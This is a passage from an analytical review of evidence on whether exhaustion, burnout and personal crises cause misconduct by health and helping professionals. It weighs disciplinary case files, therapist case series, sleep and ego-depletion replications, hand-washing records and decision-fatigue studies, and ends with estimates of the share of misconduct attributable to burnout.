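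These types closely match theories of workplace misconduct that the researchers set out before presenting their results. The depleted type, for example, comes from the disputed theory that self-control runs down with use. The study shows that some cases fit each type, but not how many of the 6,714 offenders belonged to each.

### Sexual misconduct

Of the 265 sexual misconduct cases with decisions detailed enough to analyse, 230 (87 per cent) involved male offenders. The researchers read 59 of these cases in depth, involving 24 doctors, 24 nurses and 11 allied professionals. Panels overwhelmingly recorded a sexual motive for the men. Some doctors' cases also mentioned the intimacy of long consultations or of therapy, but exhaustion hardly featured.

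Only four of the 59 offenders were women, three of them nurses and one an allied professional. Pressure at home or at work and a lack of support from the employer appeared more often in their cases than in the men's. Searle and colleagues tentatively conclude that depletion is particularly important for women who commit sexual misconduct. Four cases are too few to establish this, and Stone, Searle and colleagues (2026), in *Organisational Behaviour*, a book chapter on sexual harm in medicine, cite contrary studies in which stress weakened men's restraint more than women's.

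A man with a sexual motive may also have been exhausted, and exhaustion might explain why he stopped resisting the temptation. Panels often have to decide whether a touch was sexual, because the charge depends on it, but they have no similar need to find out whether the man was exhausted. The men's files almost never mention exhaustion, but this is only weak evidence that the men were not exhausted.

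The men's behaviour is better evidence, because some of it involved preparation that is hard to attribute to tiredness. The doctors' misconduct took place on several occasions. The allied professionals were all repeat offenders, and more than half of them had several victims. Some doctors moved gradually from proper to improper examinations, often with young women who had little experience of proper ones. Other offenders built trust by text message before they made an advance.

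Repeated incidents could still come from a love affair with one patient, so the number of victims also matters. In *Sexual Misconduct In Health And Social Care*, Searle (2019) examined 232 proven cases. Men, who made up 88 per cent of the offenders, typically targeted many people repeatedly. Women were more likely to target one person several times. The men's pattern suggests a lasting disposition or opportunity rather than a crisis.

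Stone and colleagues regard sexual misconduct as goal-directed and often repeated, but they also think stressful workplaces contribute to it by eroding self-control. They add that junior staff under stress may look to a senior colleague for protection, and that he can then exploit their dependence whether or not he is exhausted himself.

They cite "clear associations" between sexual misconduct and long working hours in the 2017 study as evidence about stressful workplaces. The original result is much weaker. Jeremy Dawson, one of the study's researchers, matched 63 cases to 49 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in England. Trusts where more staff had begun to work extra hours had more cases, but the number of cases was not linked to how much work pressure staff felt. When Dawson left out the ambulance trusts, every significant link disappeared.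 The pattern may therefore reflect something particular to ambulance work, such as paramedics treating vulnerable people in their homes.

### Theft, fraud and false records

Depletion appears more clearly in cases of dishonesty. Searle and colleagues read 72 cases classed as dishonesty, fraud or theft, a category that included stealing, false records, false expenses and paid work during sick leave. Among nurses and midwives, they found three common sources of depletion: pressure at work, trouble at home, and illness or addiction.

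One nurse said that a short-staffed care home phoned her one morning. She did not want to work but agreed to do the morning only, then stayed on because the home could find nobody for the next shift. Another said that one night the healthcare assistants ignored her calls for help, so she did their work as well. Nurses in such conditions may well leave records unfinished or sign for tasks they have not done. Dishonesty often occurred alongside poor record keeping.

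Other cases involved more deliberate deception. An off-duty midwife put on her uniform, went to a ward where she had no reason to be, posed as a temporary nurse and asked for medication. If she did this because of an addiction, treatment might remove the motive, whereas an overworked nurse who signs for tasks she has not done needs more colleagues or fewer patients.

Pressure at home or work was so common in these files that its presence explains little. The table shows how often the researchers recorded each source of pressure, under the heading "self-regulation". The right-hand column covers a separate sample of people who had lied about their qualifications, experience or right to practise.

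| Pressure recorded | Theft and other dishonesty | Qualifications fraud |
|---|---|---|
| At work only | 10 | 7 |
| At home or personal only | 27 | 11 |
| Both | 28 | 2 |
| Unknown or not recorded | 7 | 1 |
| Total cases | 72 | 21 |

Some kind of pressure was recorded in 65 of the 72 dishonesty cases (90 per cent) and in 20 of the 21 fraud cases (95 per cent). Yet Searle and colleagues conclude that none of the people who committed qualifications fraud belonged to the depleted type, so they must have used something other than pressure to tell depleted offenders from calculating ones. Forging a reference takes planning, even when the forger is under pressure.

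A change in the person's work is a better sign of exhaustion. The depleted offenders included nurses and social workers who had been promoted for good work and then began to fail at many things at once, including honesty. If a nurse with a good record starts to miss examinations, leave charts blank and then falsify them, exhaustion is a reasonable explanation. It is a much less convincing one when someone's work is otherwise in order and their only lapse makes them money.

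### Ill health, alcohol and treatment

In all three professional groups, charges of ill health clustered with charges of alcohol abuse. Among doctors, nurses and midwives, they also clustered with charges involving drugs and police cautions, and for doctors they clustered with criminal convictions as well. This suggests that many professionals who come before a panel because of their health have a problem with drink or drugs.

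Sexual misconduct was not part of that cluster. It occurred mainly alongside failure to keep professional boundaries and, among allied professionals, verbal and physical aggression. If drink or illness caused most sexual misconduct, charges of both kinds would probably occur together more often, although a panel may not pursue a drinking charge when it has a sexual assault to deal with.

Ill health and alcohol are linked partly by definition, because alcohol dependence is itself an illness. Searle and colleagues also cite research on health workers who drank to cope with stress and burnout, but the clusters cannot show whether the ill health or the drinking came first.

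Physician health programmes, which treat and monitor doctors with addictions and other illnesses, usually measure success by whether doctors relapse and whether they return to work. Good results on both would show that addicted doctors can recover, but not that addiction had caused them to mistreat patients. To test whether it had, researchers would need to compare complaints about the same doctors before the addiction, during it and after monitoring had ended.

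### The therapist in a life crisis

In *Analysts Who Commit Sexual Boundary Violations* (2003), the psychoanalysts Celenza and Gabbard report that between them they had evaluated or treated more than 200 doctors, mental health professionals and clergy after sexual violations. Of the 48 therapists Celenza had seen, 36 had been involved with only one patient, in what seemed to be a long romance. Fewer than a quarter of the more than 150 offenders Gabbard had seen were psychopathic or severely narcissistic predators.

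The typical offender in their account is a man in the middle of a crisis, such as a divorce, a bankruptcy, the death of a relative or the suicide of a patient. He and his patient come to believe they are soulmates and that each is rescuing the other. He tells her about his own problems and finds reasons to think the relationship is good for her.

Many of these therapists went on treating their other patients properly. That is hard to reconcile with burnout or general impairment, which should affect a therapist's work with everyone. It fits much better with a lonely man using one patient to meet his own needs.

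Celenza and Gabbard also describe therapists who give in to a patient rather than fall in love with her. Many of the victims they encountered were actively suicidal at the time. A therapist who cannot bear his own anger at such a patient, or the thought of losing her, may agree to one exception after another because nothing else seems to help. The exhaustion in these cases comes largely from a single treatment, so a colleague who took over or shared the case would probably help more than time off.

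In Celenza and Gabbard's account, the temporary crisis affects therapists who were already vulnerable. These therapists often depended almost entirely on work for their self-esteem, had a hidden belief in their own special powers, and had been uncomfortable with anger since childhood. Dickeson's survey gives some support to the idea of a lasting vulnerability, because grandiosity predicted a greater inclination to violate boundaries but divorce did not.

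Other clinicians describe a similar division. *A Cautionary Tale About Boundary Violations in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy and Psychoanalysis* contrasts a remorseless predator with a "lovesick" therapist who desires one patient, usually after a major blow such as the breakdown of his marriage. But some offenders fit neither type. *This couldn't happen to me* opens with a psychiatrist who treated a woman for ten years, sold her two boats she had not seen, and bought silver worth $1,600 from her for $200. The account mentions no crisis, and such a long run of deals looks more like greed.

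None of these clinicians compared offenders with colleagues who had not offended. The comparison matters because they define a crisis broadly. *This couldn't happen to me* includes retirement, changing jobs, a fall in the stock market and even promotion among the events that make therapists vulnerable. Suppose 60 per cent of offenders had gone through such an event in the past year. If 60 per cent of their colleagues had too, there would be no link between crises and offending. If only 20 per cent had, the odds of a crisis would be six times as high among the offenders, a strong link.

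### How many offenders have one victim

Celenza and Gabbard attribute some of the confusion about repeat offenders to Holroyd and Brodsky's survey, because it did not distinguish repeated sex with one patient from sex with several. They prefer a 1987 study by Gartrell and colleagues, in which 66 per cent of the offenders had one victim.

Even on that figure, repeat offenders account for at least half of all victims. Of every 100 offenders, 66 would have one victim each, for a total of 66, and the other 34 would have at least two each, for a total of at least 68. If some repeat offenders had five or ten victims, the group would account for a large majority. Celenza and Gabbard may be right that most offenders are not predators, even though most victims were harmed by someone who also harmed others.

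These figures include only known victims, and a man caught with one patient has no reason to name others.

### Why panels and clinics disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sources cover different conduct. The British files include many assaults and advances between members of staff, and in 42 of the 121 nurses' and midwives' cases the targets were only colleagues. Most of Celenza and Gabbard's offenders were therapists or clergy who became involved with people in their care, which can be a love affair in a way that groping a colleague is not.

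Clinics also see an unrepresentative sample of offenders. Celenza and Gabbard acknowledge that many predators deny everything and refuse to be evaluated. Searle found that denial was more common in cases with several targets and several incidents, so the offenders who refuse evaluation probably often have the most victims.

This could easily change the proportions. Suppose 100 offenders have one victim each and another 100 have several. If 80 of the first group but only 25 of the second agree to an evaluation, 76 per cent of the clinic's cases will have one victim. That is almost exactly Celenza's proportion, although the true figure in this example is 50 per cent.

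Celenza and Gabbard reply that other researchers found much the same. They cite Gartrell's study and the work of Schoener and colleagues, whose clients included people with complaints against them who were not suitable for rehabilitation. These studies give their reply some support, but Schoener reported a single victim in more than half of cases, not the three-quarters Celenza found, and Gartrell's figure is also lower than Celenza's.

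Disciplinary files are selective in the opposite direction, because an offender with many victims is more likely to face at least one complaint. If each victim independently has a 10 per cent chance of complaining, an offender with five victims has a 41 per cent chance of facing a complaint. A patient who believes that she and her therapist are in love has little reason to complain until the affair ends, so panels may see especially few of the relationships that Gabbard describes.

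The kind of misconduct also affects who reaches a hearing. *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada* cautions that disciplinary figures do not directly measure misconduct, because regulators may be more likely to pursue a complaint if it is sexual. Small acts of neglect, the kind of misconduct that exhaustion best explains, may seldom lead to a hearing.

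Panels and clinics also ask different questions. A clinic's evaluation usually takes several hours over two or three days. It covers the offender's marriage, recent stress and childhood, and some evaluators interview his wife. A panel mainly has to establish what he did and decide whether he should go on working. A clinic's file could therefore include a long account of a man's divorce that the panel's decision omits.

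Because of these differences, neither source gives a reliable estimate of the proportion of offenders who acted in a crisis. Clinics probably overestimate it, because they attract offenders with one victim and look for personal troubles. Panels probably underestimate it, for the opposite reasons. Both sources do, however, include some sexual offenders who had many victims and showed little sign of having been worn down.

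### Exhaustion as a plea

Offenders supply much of the information about their condition, and they have good reason to plead exhaustion, because how they explain themselves seems to affect the outcome. Searle and colleagues found that panels were more lenient with people who showed remorse and understood what they had done wrong. In the sexual misconduct cases they studied in depth, panels struck off 6 of the 24 doctors, at least temporarily, and 13 of the 24 nurses. Seven of the doctors and two of the nurses apparently escaped any sanction after expressing remorse. The nurses' offences may have been more clear-cut, but the researchers also wonder whether doctors simply "know the right things to say".

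In Searle's study, doctors and allied professionals were more likely than expected to excuse themselves by blaming other people and outside circumstances, while nurses were less likely to. The difference could reflect their actual circumstances, but it could also reflect the legal advice they received or how used they were to arguing a case.

Such a plea can be hard to weigh, as in the case of a nurse, "Mrs X", who had begun a sexual relationship with a former patient. She told the panel that she had meant to tell her employer but did not because the man was controlling. She said that he became violent, and that she felt trapped and had no support at work. Her regulator did not dispute this "very substantial personal mitigation".

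Even if the whole account was true, the violence began after the relationship had started, so it could explain why she kept the relationship secret but not why she entered into it. A panel might reasonably be lenient about the secrecy and still regard the relationship as a serious breach. Searle and colleagues use the case to illustrate the personal pressures behind women's sexual misconduct, although much of the distress in this case resulted from the misconduct. They do not report what sanction she received.

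Other pleas include so many troubles that nobody could tell which mattered. A doctor trained in Ukraine told his panel that he was unfamiliar with British practice, short of money and studying for professional examinations, and that his parents were ill. He said he had acted in panic when his life seemed to be collapsing. These pressures may all have been real, but many other doctors from abroad face several of them without being dishonest.

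Panels do not accept every explanation. One doctor who had a relationship with a patient argued that he had come to see her as a colleague because she also worked in the health service. The panel found his answers evasive and thought he was trying to "muddy the waters". It could test his story against what he knew about her treatment. A claim of exhaustion is harder to test this way, because there may be no record of how the professional felt.

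Clinics have this problem too. Celenza and Gabbard write that an offender's prospects of rehabilitation depend more on his attitude than on the facts supplied to the evaluator. They look for real concern for the patient rather than shame about a ruined reputation, and they check his story against the victim's account and the regulator's findings. But an offender who presents himself as a good man overwhelmed by a crisis may still have a better chance of returning to work than one who admits he enjoyed the power.

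Outcomes after rehabilitation are also weak evidence about the condition of offenders. Programmes typically last three to six years and combine therapy with supervision and limits on practice. In an extreme case, a male analyst may be allowed to treat only men. It is therefore hard to tell whether offenders have recovered or just have fewer opportunities to reoffend. Celenza and Gabbard are convinced that many offenders recover, but they concede that the follow-up evidence consists of later complaints, lost licences and offenders' own accounts.

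The most useful evidence of exhaustion would be records made before the misconduct was discovered, such as rotas, sick notes, requests for fewer patients or a supervisor's concerns about overwork. They would not prove that exhaustion caused the offence, but the offender could not have created them for the hearing. Regulators could collect the same records for colleagues on the same ward who faced no complaint, to see whether the offender had been under more strain.

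## Experiments and workplace records on fatigue and rule-keeping

Experimenters can tire people and then observe how they behave, so the order of events is clear. Disciplinary panels learn about a professional's exhaustion only after something has gone wrong. Hospital records can also be used to study fatigue, because they show how nurses and doctors act at the start and end of a working day. Both experiments and records cover hours or days of tiredness rather than the months of strain that lead to burnout. They are also limited to small lapses, since no researcher could ethically give a tired therapist the chance to exploit a client.

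### A night without sleep

In laboratory studies by Barnes, Schaubroeck and colleagues (*Lack of sleep and unethical conduct*, 2011), people who had slept less had less self-control and behaved less ethically. In their survey across a variety of workplaces, supervisors gave worse ratings for ethical conduct to employees who slept little or badly.

A supervisor's rating does not depend on the employee being honest, but supervisors may think worse of someone who yawns and snaps at people. A demanding job could also make employees lose sleep and separately give them reasons to cut corners. Barnes and colleagues partly addressed these problems by also comparing the same people at different times. If people behave worse after bad nights than after good ones, their lasting character cannot explain the difference, though a stressful week still could.

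Tired people may also find it harder to refuse an improper request. Eller College of Management (2014) describes a study of how well sleep-deprived people resist the bad influence of someone with power over them, and whether caffeine helps. Welsh, one of the researchers, concludes that a code of conduct may not be enough if employees are too worn down to follow it. This matters for the school psychologists whose administrators pressed them to act unethically. If tiredness makes people give in, both the pressure and the exhaustion are causes of the lapse, and removing either might prevent it.

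In *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping* (Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues, 2022), 24 adults aged 18 to 26 spent one night awake in the laboratory and another asleep at home, in random order and at least a week apart. Each morning, they answered questions about whether they would help others, for example by carrying a stranger's grocery bags or driving a co-worker home.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average willingness to help was 3.88 after a night's sleep and 3.59 after a night awake. Of the 23 people with complete answers, 18 were less willing to help when they had not slept. The drop applied to friends and colleagues as well as strangers, and changes in mood did not explain it.

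The participants only said what they would do, and because they knew whether they had slept, some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. A separate task measured behaviour directly by paying participants a dollar a minute to keep pressing a key quickly, for up to eight minutes. They kept going for an average of 5.8 minutes after a night's sleep and 4.0 minutes after a night awake. People who haven't slept therefore seem to put in less effort, even when they benefit from it.

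Few professionals go to work after a whole night awake, so Ben Simon and colleagues also had 136 people keep sleep diaries for four days. People were a little less willing to help after nights when they spent more of their time in bed awake. The number of hours they slept made no clear difference. If the same is true of nurses, a rota that gives them more time to sleep might not make them more helpful unless they also sleep better.

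The researchers then looked at more than 3 million real donations to an education charity between 2001 and 2016. The amounts given were about 10 per cent lower in the week when American clocks go forward in spring and most people lose up to an hour of sleep. In *Correction* (2023), Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues rescaled the axes of the chart of these donations but did not change the estimate.

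Donations did not fall in Arizona and Hawaii, which do not change their clocks. But few donations came from these two states, and the estimate for them is so imprecise that chance could easily explain why they differed from the rest of the country. The evidence that lost sleep caused the fall is therefore weaker than the number of donations suggests.

The review *The new science of sleep* cites research in which people who had slept an hour less were less likely to volunteer, sign petitions or vote. These acts are all optional, and someone who skips them has not broken a rule or hurt anyone. The experiments on helping are therefore most relevant to neglect. They suggest that a tired nurse may do fewer small, optional things for her patients, but they offer little reason to expect her to steal from them.

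### Whether self-control runs down

Barnes and colleagues based their predictions on ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. In a typical test of the theory, half the participants do a task that takes self-control while the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that also takes self-control, and the researchers check whether the first group does worse.

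Researchers usually express the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. A 2010 meta-analysis estimated d at 0.62. With an effect of that size, the average person who had used self-control would do worse than 73 per cent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 per cent expected with no effect.

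That estimate was almost certainly too high. Replication Index's *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* (2022) found that 69 per cent of the published results were statistically significant, although only about 13 per cent should have been, given how strong the significant results were. The gap is much larger than the one Tawfik and colleagues found in research on burnout, so results on ego depletion were probably published even more selectively.

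Groups of laboratories have since run the same tests together, after committing in advance to a method and an analysis. Such projects can publish whatever they find, so they avoid most of this distortion. The table gives the results of three: Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*; Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*; and *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021).

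| Project | People analysed | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 2,141 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| 36 laboratories, 2021 | 2,461 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| 12 laboratories, 2021 | 1,775 | 0.10 | excludes 0 |

Even at a d of 0.10, the average person who had used self-control would do worse than 54 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. In the 12-laboratory project, the effect rose to 0.16 when the researchers left out people who might have answered at random, which is still about a quarter of the 2010 estimate.

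The project by Vohs and colleagues is the hardest for defenders of the theory to dismiss. Critics had objected that the 2016 replication used unusual tasks, so specialists in ego depletion proposed the tasks for this one, and the laboratories chose those they thought most likely to work. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, half of them had to follow a harder rule that depended on whether a vowel was nearby. Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen, which was impossible for two of them. The researchers measured how long people persisted and how many attempts they made.

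In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip, and half of them had to avoid the letters "a" and "n". All of them then made estimates that required some thought, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

The people who had to avoid two letters found their task far harder than the comparison group did, but they were almost exactly as good at estimating (d = 0.01). The harder rule for crossing out letters was a much milder strain, yet people who had followed it gave up on the figures slightly sooner (d = 0.15). If self-control were a store that runs down, the greater strain should have had the greater effect. But the second tasks were different, and tiredness may simply affect persistence more than reasoning.

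Vohs and colleagues also compared how well their data fitted no effect and an effect of around 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 estimates. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect than if it was around 0.30. They excluded 30 per cent of participants under rules set in advance, mostly for making too many errors, not being native speakers or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, so a very small effect may well exist.

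Defenders of the theory reply that such experiments hardly tire anyone. Unsafe Science's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* cites Junhua Dang's reanalysis of the 2016 data, in which the laboratories mostly failed to deplete people's self-control but got the predicted result to the extent that they succeeded. The data from Vohs and colleagues fit this objection. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had done the demanding task rated their fatigue at 3.3, and the others at 2.9. The effect also seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue.

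But the laboratories randomized only whether people got a demanding or an easy task, not how tired it made them feel. Someone who finds eight minutes of crossing out letters exhausting may have arrived tired, or may dislike tedious tasks and give up on them early. Such people would do worse on the second task even if the first had not tired them.

The replications therefore leave open whether a 12-hour shift weakens a nurse's self-control. But they show that a few minutes of effort has little or no effect, so a teacher who humiliates a pupil cannot plausibly blame the self-control she used in the previous lesson. None of the tasks let people cheat or be cruel, so the replications test only whether effort weakens self-control. Sleepless people might still behave worse for some other reason.

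Tired people may still be able to control themselves but be less willing to make the effort. This would explain why Ben Simon and colleagues found that sleepless people stopped pressing the key sooner even though they were losing money. If so, a tired nurse should cut corners mainly where little seems to be at stake or nobody is likely to notice, and still take care over a dangerous injection. If her self-control had run out instead, she would be as likely to make a dangerous mistake as a trivial one.

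### Hand washing over a hospital shift

Hand washing is a good test of whether tired staff keep rules, because hospital workers must do it many times a day and rarely see the consequences of skipping it. Dai, Milkman and colleagues studied it using electronic records in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off from Work*. The records covered 4,157 caregivers in 35 American hospitals over three years, according to Relias Media's *Hand-Washing Compliance Declines at the End of Hospital Workers’ Shift*. Staff wore badges, and sensors in the soap and sanitiser dispensers recorded who used them. About two-thirds of the staff were nurses and 4 per cent were doctors, according to Newswise's *Hospital Workers Wash Hands Less Frequently Toward End of Shift, Study Finds*.

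In the first hour of work, staff washed their hands about 43 per cent of the times they should have. By the last hour of a 12-hour shift, the figure had fallen to 35 per cent, and the fall was greater on busier shifts. These figures come from *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on the American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet.

The fall is large enough to matter, but even rested staff broke the rule more often than they kept it. Staff missed 57 of every 100 required washes in the first hour and 65 in the last. Keeping everyone as fresh as in the first hour would still leave most of the missed washes. Usual ward practice, the position of the dispensers and a lack of time probably account for far more of them than tiredness does.

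Some of the fall in hand-washing may come from hurry rather than tiredness. Staff near the end of a shift may be rushing to finish their tasks before they hand over, and a rested person in the same hurry might also skip washing their hands. The greater fall on busy shifts fits both explanations, because busy staff are more tired and have less time.

Each missed wash is a minor breach of duty, but many together can be dangerous. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* suggests that a decline in such routine precautions can lead to tens of thousands of deaths a year. This total depends on how many infections a missed wash causes, which the badges cannot measure. Such totals still show that the lapses most clearly connected with tiredness can be harmful even though they are small and unintentional.

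### Easier decisions late in the day

Other researchers have looked for "decision fatigue", a shift towards easier or safer choices after making many decisions. In the most famous study, Israeli judges were much more likely to grant prisoners parole early in the day or just after a meal break. Critics argue that the study overestimated the effect.

An easier choice is not necessarily unethical. A nurse who is unsure about a caller may be right to send him to a doctor. But a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic because it is quicker than explaining why the patient does not need one has put her own convenience before his interests, and doing this often is a form of neglect.

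Two large studies compare doctors' decisions early and late in the day. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) analysed 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian family doctors. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed just over 2 million consultations by 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics. The table shows how often the doctors made each decision, without adjusting for differences between patients.

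| Decision | Early in the day | Late in the day |
|---|---|---|
| **Australia: first and 40th patient** | | |
| Antibiotics | 10% | 16.6% |
| Statins, which lower cholesterol | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| **Israeli army: 8 to 9 am and 4 to 5 pm** | | |
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from particular duties | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Antibiotics for colds and similar infections | 9.7% | 8.8% |
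| Spinal X-ray for back pain | 1.6% | 1.4% |

The Australian figures could mean that tired doctors prescribe what patients ask for and forget drugs that prevent future illness, but differences between doctors could also explain some of the pattern. The average doctor saw only 15 patients a day, and one who sees 40 may prescribe antibiotics freely from the first patient onwards. After Maier and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and patients, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7 per cent over 15 patients. At that rate, a doctor with a 10 per cent chance of prescribing an antibiotic to the first patient would have only about a 12 per cent chance with the 40th. The odds changed more for preventive drugs, falling by 21 per cent for statins and 25 per cent for osteoporosis drugs.

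Maier and colleagues adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but not for the reason for the visit. If people book routine check-ups in the morning and those with sudden infections take the remaining afternoon appointments, doctors would prescribe more antibiotics and fewer statins later in the day even if they never got tired.

The study also examined prescriptions for two groups of addictive drugs, opioids and benzodiazepines (a type of sedative). If tired doctors prescribe more to avoid arguments with patients who ask for drugs, these prescriptions should also rise over the day. Opioid prescriptions did not change, and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell slightly, though the fall did not reappear in data from earlier years. Doctors may take more care over these drugs because the danger is obvious, which would fit the idea that tired people save effort mainly where the stakes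 seem low.

In the army clinics, doctors gave less sick leave and fewer exemptions from duties as the day went on. Army doctors serve both the patient and the unit, which wants its soldiers on duty. Gutman and colleagues suggest that tired doctors find it easier to side with the organisation. If so, patients lose out when a doctor with divided loyalties is tired.

A simpler explanation is that soldiers who wake up ill go to the clinic first thing in the morning. Patients who come at four in the afternoon may be less ill on average and need less sick leave. This doesn't explain why emergency referrals were more common late in the day. However, a doctor whose clinic is about to close cannot keep a patient for observation and may send him to hospital to be safe. Lunch had no consistent effect either. The rate of exemptions rose from 5.9 to 7.0 per cent between noon and one o'clock, while the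 rate of sick leave stayed almost the same.

The two studies also had different results for antibiotic prescribing, the most common example of decision fatigue in medicine. In the army clinics, antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend over the day.

Researchers can also easily read decision fatigue into a result once they have seen it. Fewer prescriptions, more prescriptions, less sick leave and more referrals can all seem like the easier choice in hindsight. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the whole field in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. To avoid the problem in their own study, they specified their predictions and analysis, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the data.

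Researchers studied records of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish telephone helpline. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, because that is the safe choice, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

Their best comparison came from the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the later shift had worked about half an hour and taken four. Callers went to either group more or less at random, so both dealt with the same mix of patients. The researchers also compared calls just before a break with calls just after one.

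The nurses' decisions did not change with fatigue in either comparison. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. These results are stronger evidence than the Israeli study's, because its million extra consultations cannot correct for sicker patients coming in the morning.

The Swedish result seems to contradict an earlier study of a similar service. Allan and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline. With each call after a break, the odds that a nurse would send the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5 per cent, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023). The number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no difference.

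The two studies agree that time at work has no clear effect, and differ only about breaks. The Scottish study's increase of 5.5 per cent per call compounds to about 31 per cent over five calls. Andersson and colleagues designed their tests to detect a rise of about 50 per cent in the odds, and their comparison around breaks required only five calls on each side, so they could have missed an effect that small. They accept that a weaker form of decision fatigue may exist. But the Scottish researchers could not compare rested and tired nurses in the same random way, so their result needs confirmation.

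The number of patients a doctor has may matter more than tiredness. *‘Decision fatigue’ in hospitalists*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports on research at two large American teaching hospitals. Signs of poor decisions by hospital doctors, such as giving patients drugs they should not have had, had more to do with how many patients the doctors had than with how many days in a row they had worked. The researchers attributed this to decision fatigue, but doctors with more patients may have had less time to check each prescription.

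### What trials of rest and support would have to measure

Randomised trials in real workplaces could separate tiredness from most of these other causes. A hospital group could shorten shifts on randomly chosen wards and compare conduct there with conduct on the other wards. But shorter shifts mean more handovers, and the incoming doctor or nurse may not know what the last one noticed. If a trial found no fall in errors, it could be because tiredness causes few errors, or because handover errors replaced the ones that shorter shifts prevented.

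Hand washing would be a better measure of conduct for such a trial. A nurse does not need to know a patient's history to wash her hands, so extra handovers should make little difference. The badges also already record whether she washes them. If staff on shorter shifts followed the rule more often, tiredness would be a likely cause of the lapses on longer shifts.

Trials of programmes that reduce burnout can show whether burnout causes misconduct only if researchers measure conduct as well as burnout. Staff reports of their own conduct are unreliable for this purpose, because after weeks of sessions about stress and self-criticism, staff may judge their behaviour more kindly and so report fewer lapses without committing fewer. Patients or pupils who do not know which staff took part would give more reliable reports.

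A trial also has to test help for exhaustion separately from anything else that might improve conduct, unlike the Ugandan school trial, which combined help for stress with training about discipline. Researchers could randomly assign schools to receive help for stress, training about discipline, both or neither. The surveys of East African teachers suggest that the training would do more, because teachers' violence was more closely linked to their approval of violence than to their stress. But tired teachers might need help with stress before they could put the training into practice, in which case schools that received both would improve by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

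Sexual contact with clients is too rare for this kind of test. Suppose 5 per cent of therapists have such contact at some point in a 25-year career, or about 0.2 per cent each year. If a programme for exhausted therapists halved that rate, a one-year trial would need about 23,500 therapists in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also depend on offenders admitting the contact.

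Researchers could instead use appointment systems and phone records to measure the small steps that often precede abuse, such as sessions that run over and late-night messages. This would avoid relying on the therapist's honesty. Many therapists who run over never exploit anyone, so fewer long sessions would not prove that the programme prevented abuse. But if less exhausted therapists let sessions run over just as often, there would be little reason to expect rest to prevent the more serious violations that sometimes follow.

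## How much misconduct these states could account for

Surveys and case files can show that exhausted or troubled professionals lapse more often than their colleagues. That difference alone doesn't establish what share of all lapses would disappear if nobody were exhausted or troubled. Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction and use it to estimate, for example, how many cases of lung cancer are due to smoking. For helping professionals, it suggests that exhaustion and personal troubles account for a modest part of neglect and harsh treatment. Burnout probably accounts for very little exploitation, while the share due to personal crises is highly uncertain.

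### The attributable fraction

Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, trace the usual formula to Morton Levin, who devised it for smoking and lung cancer:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of professionals in the state, and RR, the risk ratio, is the risk of a lapse for those in the state divided by the risk for everyone else.

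Suppose 40 per cent of doctors are burnt out, and a researcher treats an odds ratio of 2.3, roughly the pooled figure for low professionalism, as a ratio of risks. Then p(RR − 1) is 0.4 × 1.3, or 0.52, and the attributable fraction is 0.52 / 1.52, or 34 per cent.

That answer is too high, because an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of risks when lapses are common. If 20 per cent of doctors without burnout lapse, an odds ratio of 2.3 means that 36.5 per cent of doctors with burnout do. The ratio of risks is then about 1.83, and the fraction falls to 25 per cent. Counting doctors gives the same result. Of 1,000 doctors, 146 of the 400 with burnout lapse and so do 120 of the other 600, a total of 266. Without burnout, only 80 of the 400 would have lapsed, which is 66 fewer, or about a quarter of the total.

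Confounding lowers the figure again. If heavy workloads or other factors explain half of the excess risk, the ratio falls from 1.83 to 1.41 and the fraction to about 14 per cent. The same published odds ratio can therefore be used to claim that burnout causes a third of lapses or a seventh.

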